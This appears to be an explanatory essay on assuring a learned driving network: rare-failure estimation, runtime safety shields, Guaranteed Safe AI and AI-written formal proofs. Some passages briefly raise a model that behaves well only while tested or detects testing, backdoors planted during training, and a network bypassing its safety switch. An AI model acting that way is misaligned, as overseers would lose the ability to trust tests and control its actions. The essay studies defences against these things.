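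All three estimates are reasonable given what the engineers know at the time, but none is a guarantee, because nothing limits how much the next discovery could change it. The individual miss rates prove only that the probability of a double miss is between 0 and 0.01.

The default assumption is riskiest for mechanisms that nobody has noticed, such as the component that cancels braking for a certain coat pattern. An estimate that omits this component will greatly understate the risk to people wearing that coat. ARC discusses a similar case in an image classifier, where researchers assume that no neuron cancels a curve detector unless someone has found one. This is sensible in ordinary research, but a safety engineer is looking for such exceptions. ARC hopes to make its conclusions robust by searching thoroughly for structure.

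For the models that pick the largest number, ARC's heuristic estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the lower bounds from the compact proofs, because the estimates approximate the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

### Estimates that don't extrapolate from tests

ARC's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* further requires that an estimate come from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis of a network with n-bit inputs suggests an average output of 0, but 100 test inputs all give 1. A statistician would estimate an average close to 1. ARC's method counts the 100 known outputs and keeps the estimate of 0 for all other inputs, which gives an average of 100/2ⁿ. Changing the estimate further requires an explanation of why the outputs are 1.

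A clean test record can't make the estimate more favourable unless there is a reason in the network for the good behaviour to continue. This rule makes sense for a network that might behave well only when someone is testing it, though it would be strange for ordinary data.

Knowing a network's structure can also help estimate probabilities too small to measure by sampling. In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, and multiplying them gives 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples. The calculation depends heavily on independence. If the three conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be a trillion times higher.

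### Very rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating very small probabilities. Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 tokens that the model ranks first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. In that many ordinary random samples, most of these tokens would probably never rank first.

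| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-token importance sampling | Makes tokens that favour the target output more common, each position separately | Better of the two importance-sampling methods on smaller models |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | Changes one token at a time in a random walk towards inputs that favour the target | Better of the two on larger models |
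| Quadratic logit decomposition | Recombines parts of recorded activations | Worse than both importance-sampling methods |
| Gaussian logit difference | Fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score | Barely better than a constant guess |

The importance-sampling methods correct for the altered inputs as rare-event simulation does. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumes, as with the two detectors, that they are independent. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the target token.

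Importance sampling performed better, but it can't work when inputs that cause the rare output are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of that hash's probability. A planted coat pattern could be just as hard to find, and treating the network as random wouldn't reveal it either, because someone put it there on purpose.

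Every method in the comparison also had some help that engineers wouldn't have in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a curve fitted to tokens whose probabilities they had measured with 4.3 billion runs per model and kind of input. Even with that many runs, a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times, so the lowest reference values are rough. The experiment also covers only single output tokens and inputs whose tokens are independent of each other, whereas a harmful plan or a collision involves a long sequence of outputs.

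*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a new scoring rule and a method that approaches the rare output in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion might be split into nine stages, each passed by one in ten of the runs that reach it. Multiplying the nine measured rates gives an estimate of the event's probability, and no stage needs many samples.

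### Random networks and trained ones

ARC's strongest result so far is for networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running it on any input. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are plain layered networks, like most of those in the verification competitions.

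The method resembles bound propagation, but it describes the typical values at each layer instead of their range. It starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates those of each layer in turn. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. More accurate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from a joint normal distribution.

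In networks 256 neurons wide with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of random sampling with the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their squared error was 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth, the method outperforms sampling once the network is wide enough, but the proof covers only polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs.

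The method is particularly good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With as much computation as 5,695 runs, its error was below 30 per cent for probabilities of about one in 570,000. It outperformed all the alternatives for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. The calculation is also differentiable, so engineers could in principle train a network to reduce the estimated probability of a failure that has never occurred in training.

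ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, another 2026 update, reports similar success on random mathematical problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula. Random problems suit the method because they usually contain no hidden structure. Training creates structure, and ARC has made much less progress on trained networks.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of tiny trained networks. One family of these networks finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC fully understands a 10-parameter network that handles lists of two numbers. Its researchers divided the possible inputs into a few regions, checked the network's formula in each, and calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They more or less understand a 32-parameter network that handles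 lists of three numbers.

ARC's researchers do not fully understand a network with 432 parameters that takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They know roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute. One computes the largest positive number seen so far, excluding the most recent number. But most of the other neurons have dense connections, and the approximation errors add up. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its structure as efficiently as random sampling does.

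In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director Paul Christiano describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the regularity, so that a search could explain a network about as fast as training creates it. Christiano gives the second bet less than a 50 per cent chance of being right, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI takes over its work.

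### What the delivery vehicle would require

A driving network might have ten million parameters, more than 20,000 times as many as the network that ARC can't yet explain. To write a compact proof, engineers would need to explain nearly all of the driving network and keep the leftover errors small through dozens of layers. They might make this easier by training the network to have simpler internal patterns, as they already train networks to be easier to verify.

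The proved accuracy would also have to be much higher. In the vehicle's safety case, the network may miss at most one occupied crossing in four million, an accuracy of 99.999975 per cent. The shorter proofs for the models that pick the largest of four numbers established an accuracy of 95.31 per cent at best. Those proofs also relied on a complete list of possible inputs, which doesn't exist for images of a street.

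A heuristic estimate can tolerate leftover errors, but ARC's methods would have to work on deep, trained networks and on realistic images. ARC researcher Mike Winer discusses both problems in a personal post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure in a trained network and using it in an estimate. Winer considers good toy examples essential and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC also expects to have to monitor training, because a planted mechanism may be undetectable in the finished weights. An operator who buys a finished network would therefore need its training record.

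For realistic inputs, Winer suggests learning a description of the data from samples and then calculating how the network responds to it. Sampling is less dangerous for this step, because nobody has optimised the street to look safe in tests. But the description would have to include cases such as people in grey coats at dusk, and ARC has spent very little time on this part so far.

Even a working estimator would not give the operator a bound for the safety case. A high estimate would still be a good reason to keep the vehicle off the road despite a clean test record. The method would need a long record of correct predictions on trained networks whose failure rates engineers had measured independently before a low estimate could replace any of the 12 million occupied test crossings that the safety case requires.

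## Limits enforced outside the learned model

Engineers may never prove that the delivery vehicle's network detects every pedestrian, but they can limit the damage when it fails by putting a runtime shield, also called a safety filter, between the network and the brakes. The shield checks each command and replaces any that could break the specification. It can be a short piece of ordinary code, which makes it far easier to verify than the network.

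### A backup controller that takes over in time

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the best-known design, Simplex, in the 1990s. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple backup controller, and a switch that selects between them. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its flight computer has a sophisticated new controller and a secondary one that uses the control laws of the older 747.

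The engineers first work out the recoverable set R, which contains every state from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. If the backup is full braking, R contains the states in which the vehicle can still stop before the obstacle. At each step, the switch does the following:

1. It takes the command that the network proposes.
2. It computes every state the vehicle could reach by the next step under that command.
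3. If all of these states are in R, it passes the command on. Otherwise it hands control to the backup.

A vehicle that starts in R never leaves it. The switch approves a command only if it leads to another state in R, and the backup controller keeps the vehicle in R by the definition of the set. This argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it holds whatever the network outputs.

It assumes that the network can't bypass the switch, overwrite its memory or use up its processor time. It also requires a backup action that is safe from every state in R. Stopping suits a slow delivery vehicle, although the car behind may hit it. An aircraft needs a more complex backup action.

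### When to brake

Suppose a faster model of the delivery vehicle travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds and then slow it by 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres

The switch must therefore start braking before the obstacle is closer than 21.75 metres. If the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 2 metres, an obstacle measured at 23.75 metres may be only 21.75 metres away, so the switch must brake at a measured distance of 23.75 metres.

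Other errors need their own margins. If the speedometer reads 5 per cent low, the vehicle is travelling at 15.75 metres per second and needs another 2.1 metres to stop. If the network is accelerating the vehicle at 2 metres per second squared when the switch intervenes, and the vehicle keeps accelerating until the brakes respond, it needs another metre. If the switch checks the distance only ten times a second, the vehicle can travel 1.5 metres between checks.

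On a wet road the brakes might achieve only 3 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is then

3 + 15²/(2 × 3) = 40.5 metres

Switching at 23.75 metres is now much too late. Even if the distance reading is exact, the vehicle hits the obstacle at about 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The software behaves exactly as proved, but the guarantee fails because the assumption about grip is false.

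The engineers could always assume a wet road and trigger the brakes at 42.5 metres, but the vehicle would then brake earlier than necessary on dry roads. They could also keep the trigger at 23.75 metres and limit the speed to 10.8 metres per second (39 km/h) whenever the road is wet, but the vehicle would then need a reliable way to detect a wet road. Neither plan covers ice, where stopping takes 115.5 metres at a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

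### Shields for separate choices

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions, such as "left", "right" and "forward". In 2015, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced the term "shield" for a program that corrects such choices. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

Suppose a robot is moving along a row of cells towards an obstacle. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and it then moves as many cells as its new speed. It is 6 cells from the obstacle and its speed is 2. If it accelerates to 3, it will be 3 cells away. Even if it then brakes as hard as it can, it will move 2 cells and then 1 more, and hit the obstacle. A shield therefore has to block the acceleration two steps before the crash.

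Engineers can compute which actions to block by working backwards from crashes. They list all crash states, then add any state where every available action could lead to a listed state. They repeat this until there is nothing left to add. For the robot, a state with distance d and speed s stays off the list if d is greater than s(s − 1)/2. During operation, the shield permits only actions that can't lead to a listed state.

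If other people or vehicles are present, the calculation treats them as opponents who make the worst moves the environment model allows. A shield computed for pedestrians who run at up to 2 metres per second therefore does not guarantee protection against one who runs at 3. Each additional person or object multiplies the number of states, so engineers usually compute shields for a simplified version of the world.

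A shield can replace a bad action after the controller has chosen it, or remove bad actions before the controller chooses. Removing them beforehand suits controllers that pick actions at random.

### Barrier-function filters

A switch that brakes fully at the last moment makes for an unpleasant ride. Filters that use barrier functions correct the command gradually. They limit how fast the safety margin may shrink, a condition that engineers can otherwise try to prove about the network itself.

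For the faster vehicle, ignoring the brake delay, the margin is m = d − v²/12. The barrier condition v(1 + a/6) ≤ αm then gives an upper limit on the acceleration a:

a ≤ 6(αm/v − 1)

With α = 1 per second and a speed of 15 metres per second, the limit is 0 when the obstacle is 33.75 metres away. At 30 metres it is −1.5, so the vehicle must brake by at least 1.5 metres per second squared. At 25 metres it is −3.5, and at 18.75 metres it is −6, which is full braking. The filter passes on the network's command if it is within the limit, and otherwise replaces it with the limit.

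When the network controls several things at once, such as steering and braking, the filter searches for the command that meets the barrier conditions and is closest to the one proposed, measured by the sum of squared differences. Ames and colleagues popularised this method in the 2010s, using cruise control as one example. If the conditions are linear in the command, a small computer can solve the problem many times a second.

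When a filter has to satisfy several conditions at once, there may be no command that meets them all. For example, one condition may require hard braking because a pedestrian is ahead, while another forbids it because a lorry is close behind. Engineers have to prove that a permitted command always exists, or decide in advance which condition takes priority.

### The filter's own sensor

All three designs depend on a distance reading. If that reading comes from the same network that fails to detect a pedestrian in a grey coat, the filter will not brake for the pedestrian. A verified filter therefore needs a separate, trustworthy source, such as radar or a laser scanner, and evidence of how large that source's errors can be. The permitted error can vary from state to state, as in a perception contract.

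A 2-metre margin covers a sensor that measures the distance slightly wrong, but not one that misses the obstacle. Suppose the sensor fails this way at one occupied crossing in 10,000. A fleet that meets 200,000 occupied crossings a day would have 20 such failures daily. Most would do no harm, because the network would usually brake anyway. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the two kinds of failure are independent, both will happen at the same crossing about once every 50 days. Heavy rain could affect both the camera and the laser scanner, which would make joint failures more frequent.

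### Rules about actions and rules about outcomes

The less information a filter needs about the world, the easier its guarantee is to trust. The table compares rules for the vehicle, a robot arm and a software agent.

| Rule | What the filter must know | What could still break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Never command more than 5 km/h | The command | A fault in the filter or its computer |
| Never travel faster than 5 km/h | Wheel speed | Failed brakes on a hill |
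| Never apply more than a set motor torque | Motor current | A faulty current sensor |
| Never open a file outside one folder | The request | A bug in the operating system |
| Never drive into an object | Distance, speed and grip | A missed object or a wet road |
| Never enter an occupied crossing | Whether someone is there, and whether the vehicle can stop | Any perception error that hides a person |

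A limit on force can protect people even if the system doesn't recognise them. A motor limited to 20 newton metres can't push steadily with more than 25 newtons at the end of an arm 0.8 metres long, not counting the arm's own weight. A moving arm can hit harder than that because of its momentum, so engineers also have to limit its speed. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, sets different contact limits for different parts of the body.

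Permissions work similarly in software. An operator who wants to stop an AI agent from deleting customer records can give it an account that can only read them. The agent may still misread the records or give someone bad advice, but the database will reject its delete commands. The operator doesn't need to build a filter that recognises every harmful request, which would be much harder.

People mostly care about outcomes, so someone still has to show that a limit on actions prevents the harm. Often the limit only reduces it. A vehicle limited to 5 km/h can still injure a child, and an agent with read-only access can still pass on what it reads.

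### Guaranteed Safe AI

The braking filter relies on an equation for the vehicle's motion, a rule about obstacles and a proof that connects the two. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose assurance with the same structure for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
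- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

The certificate can be a proof that covers every input or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where neither is possible, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier does more computation. This estimate may still be far off when the computation stops.

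The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. It also has to handle two kinds of uncertainty. If engineers know that 5 per cent of roads are wet, they can put that probability into the model. If they know only that braking deceleration will be between 3 and 6 metres per second squared, and not how likely each value is, the proof has to hold for the whole range. Economists call this second kind Knightian uncertainty.

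The specification may be even harder to write. A rule that an AI system must never harm a human requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both but acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, to rely less on any single one being right.

Proponents of enforcing limits outside the learned model mainly argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also detect that it is being tested. Advanced AI is also likely to create new situations itself, so developers should assume that future conditions will differ from the tests.

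The present state of AI has been compared to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers could measure how steel behaves under load, and nobody has a similar theory of how people will react to an AI system's actions.

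### Dickson's objections and the replies

*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (Dickson, 2024) also compares Guaranteed Safe AI to structural engineering, in which engineers use models of physical forces to estimate the tolerances of bridges and buildings. Dickson argues that supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI hope for far more than this, very strong proofs about the real world, but will get, at best, guarantees about rough approximations that hold for short periods.

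Supporters reply that rough models are good enough for bridges, which stand for a long time. They add that a proof has a social benefit, because anyone can check that a design follows the accepted rules without trusting the expert who drew it up. This is a good reply for bridges and brakes, where long experience has shown that the rules work, but it is weaker for new technology, where a proof could show only that the design follows untested rules.

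Dickson also objects that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a verifier could reason from. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, disagrees. He points out that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together account for everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models. Other participants in the debate answer that deriving the behaviour of freezing water from particle physics takes many separate approximations, most of which rely on measurements.

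The proof for the delivery vehicle relies on a measured figure for the grip between tyre and road, rather than on fundamental physical laws. That figure was wrong on the wet road, and better physics would not have helped unless the vehicle had also detected that the road was wet.

Dickson raises a related objection that even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the initial state of the world, which are hard to collect. The reply is that engineers should design systems whose safety can be verified. For example, they can choose a speed low enough for a vehicle to stop on any surface it might meet, so that it doesn't have to measure the surface. This works well when the possible conditions have a known limit, but it helps much less with Dickson's larger examples, such as preventing the release of an engineered virus.

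Finally, Dickson notes that industry has made little use of formal methods, despite decades of research. Omohundro accepts this as some evidence of difficulty but expects attackers to become more capable, which would make proofs more valuable, and AI to make proofs much easier to write. When Omohundro replied, several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. The software proofs of autumn 2026 support Omohundro's prediction that proofs would become easier to write.

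A further objection in the same debate is that proving a program will never harm other systems would require a model of every system it might contact. For example, a particular series of ordinary requests to a database server elsewhere on the internet could trigger an unknown bug. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA will never harm the human body would be harder still.

Omohundro responded by narrowing the aim. An untrusted AI would supply a design, a program or a control action together with a proof that it meets a stated goal, and a trusted checker would accept it only if the proof is valid. The main purpose would be to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. This avoids having to prove anything about the AI itself, but another participant pointed out that the AI could still do harm outside the protected infrastructure.

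### ARIA changes course

David Dalrymple directs the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The programme originally planned to build mathematical tools for assurance and to pay a dedicated team to develop specialised AI systems that could use them. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple published on 28 November, explains why the agency had stopped that team's selection close to the application deadline.

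The reason was the speed of AI progress. Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and measurements by the evaluation group METR showed the same pattern. Dalrymple therefore expected ordinary commercial models to have many of the necessary skills soon, which made a separate team much less valuable.

ARIA decided instead to extend the tools, which had been intended for physical control systems, to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections now used by power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Dalrymple said the focus changed because results come faster in information technology and because people will need tools to oversee AI systems that carry out long research tasks on their own.

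ARIA also planned to release the tools as open source so that AI companies could train models on them. A proof checker gives a useful training signal because it is harder to cheat than a set of tests. A program can pass every test by handling only the tested cases, but a valid proof has to cover every possible case.

Dalrymple cites HACMS, an earlier American programme, as evidence that verified software can resist attack. In one exercise, attackers started with full control of a drone's camera software but couldn't break into the rest of its flight computer. A safety filter needs the same kind of separation from the network whose commands it checks.

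### Proofs that AI writes

Formal verification of software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. According to Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026), Claude wrote a billion lines for Rocq, a program that checks proofs.

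The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to open-source software to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that, for 239 of the project's test programs, every input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code). There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could never cover them all.

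The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed memory budget. They cover the parts of each library that the test programs use, in some cases after Claude patched bugs. They don't show that the libraries give correct answers. For example, an image decoder that turned every image upside down could still satisfy the proven property if no assertion checked for this.

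On 10 November, Google DeepMind announced a more demanding kind of proof. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes how a system called AlphaProof Code verified core protections of the messaging service Signal, down to the machine instructions. The proofs apply to a small command-line program linked to Signal's library and cover how two people set up a session and exchange messages, but not key generation or the rest of the library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

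The proofs show that messages stay confidential and authentic against attackers with ordinary computers. They also show that such an attacker who steals current keys can't read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. These results assume that the underlying encryption methods are as strong as cryptographers believe. A separate proof, which treats those methods as ideal, shows that the initial exchange of secrets is safe from a future quantum computer.

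AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof in four weeks. Nobody has to read them, because the small core of Lean, a proof checker, has verified each step. But people have to trust about 26,000 lines that define the security goals and the processor's behaviour. Ganglani (2026) reports in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* that human experts reviewed every specification, and that the proofs don't rule out crashes or memory leaks. To check the specifications, the researchers put two old bugs back into the program, and the system proved that each violated a security theorem.

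In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) verified 16,700 lines of cryptographic code with 237,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote the proofs on their own, but experts still had to design and review the formal versions of the cryptographic standards. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) describes a proof about a complete compiled program for x86, the processor type in most desktop computers. Such a proof doesn't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

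Errors can remain in whatever a proof leaves out. In kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tested a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software the program ran on. According to results quoted in jmason.ie's post of the same name (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code, and both bugs found were outside the part the proofs covered.

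*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing the right specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Signal and cryptography projects also support this conclusion, since both still relied on experts for the specifications.

### What a software proof adds to the vehicle

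These methods are well suited to the braking filter, which is ordinary code with a short specification. It must command full braking when the measured distance is 23.75 metres or less. An AI agent could probably prove that the filter's compiled program meets this specification, never crashes and, given an accurate model of the processor's timing, always responds in time. A second proof could show that the vehicle stops before the obstacle if the speed, delay, braking and sensor error stay within their limits.

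If someone had mistakenly typed 2.375 metres into both the program and its specification, the first proof would still succeed, but the second would fail because that distance is too short under the equations of motion. Neither proof can show whether the road is wet, so the operator still has to measure grip and sensor errors on the street.

The vehicle's network also runs on ordinary code, which multiplies matrices and applies ReLUs. An AI agent could verify that this code calculates correctly and never reads outside its memory. The proof would apply equally to a well-trained network and to one with random weights, because it covers how the code uses the weights, not whether the network detects pedestrians. To prove that the network detects pedestrians, the agent would need a specification of which images contain one, and making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide that specification.
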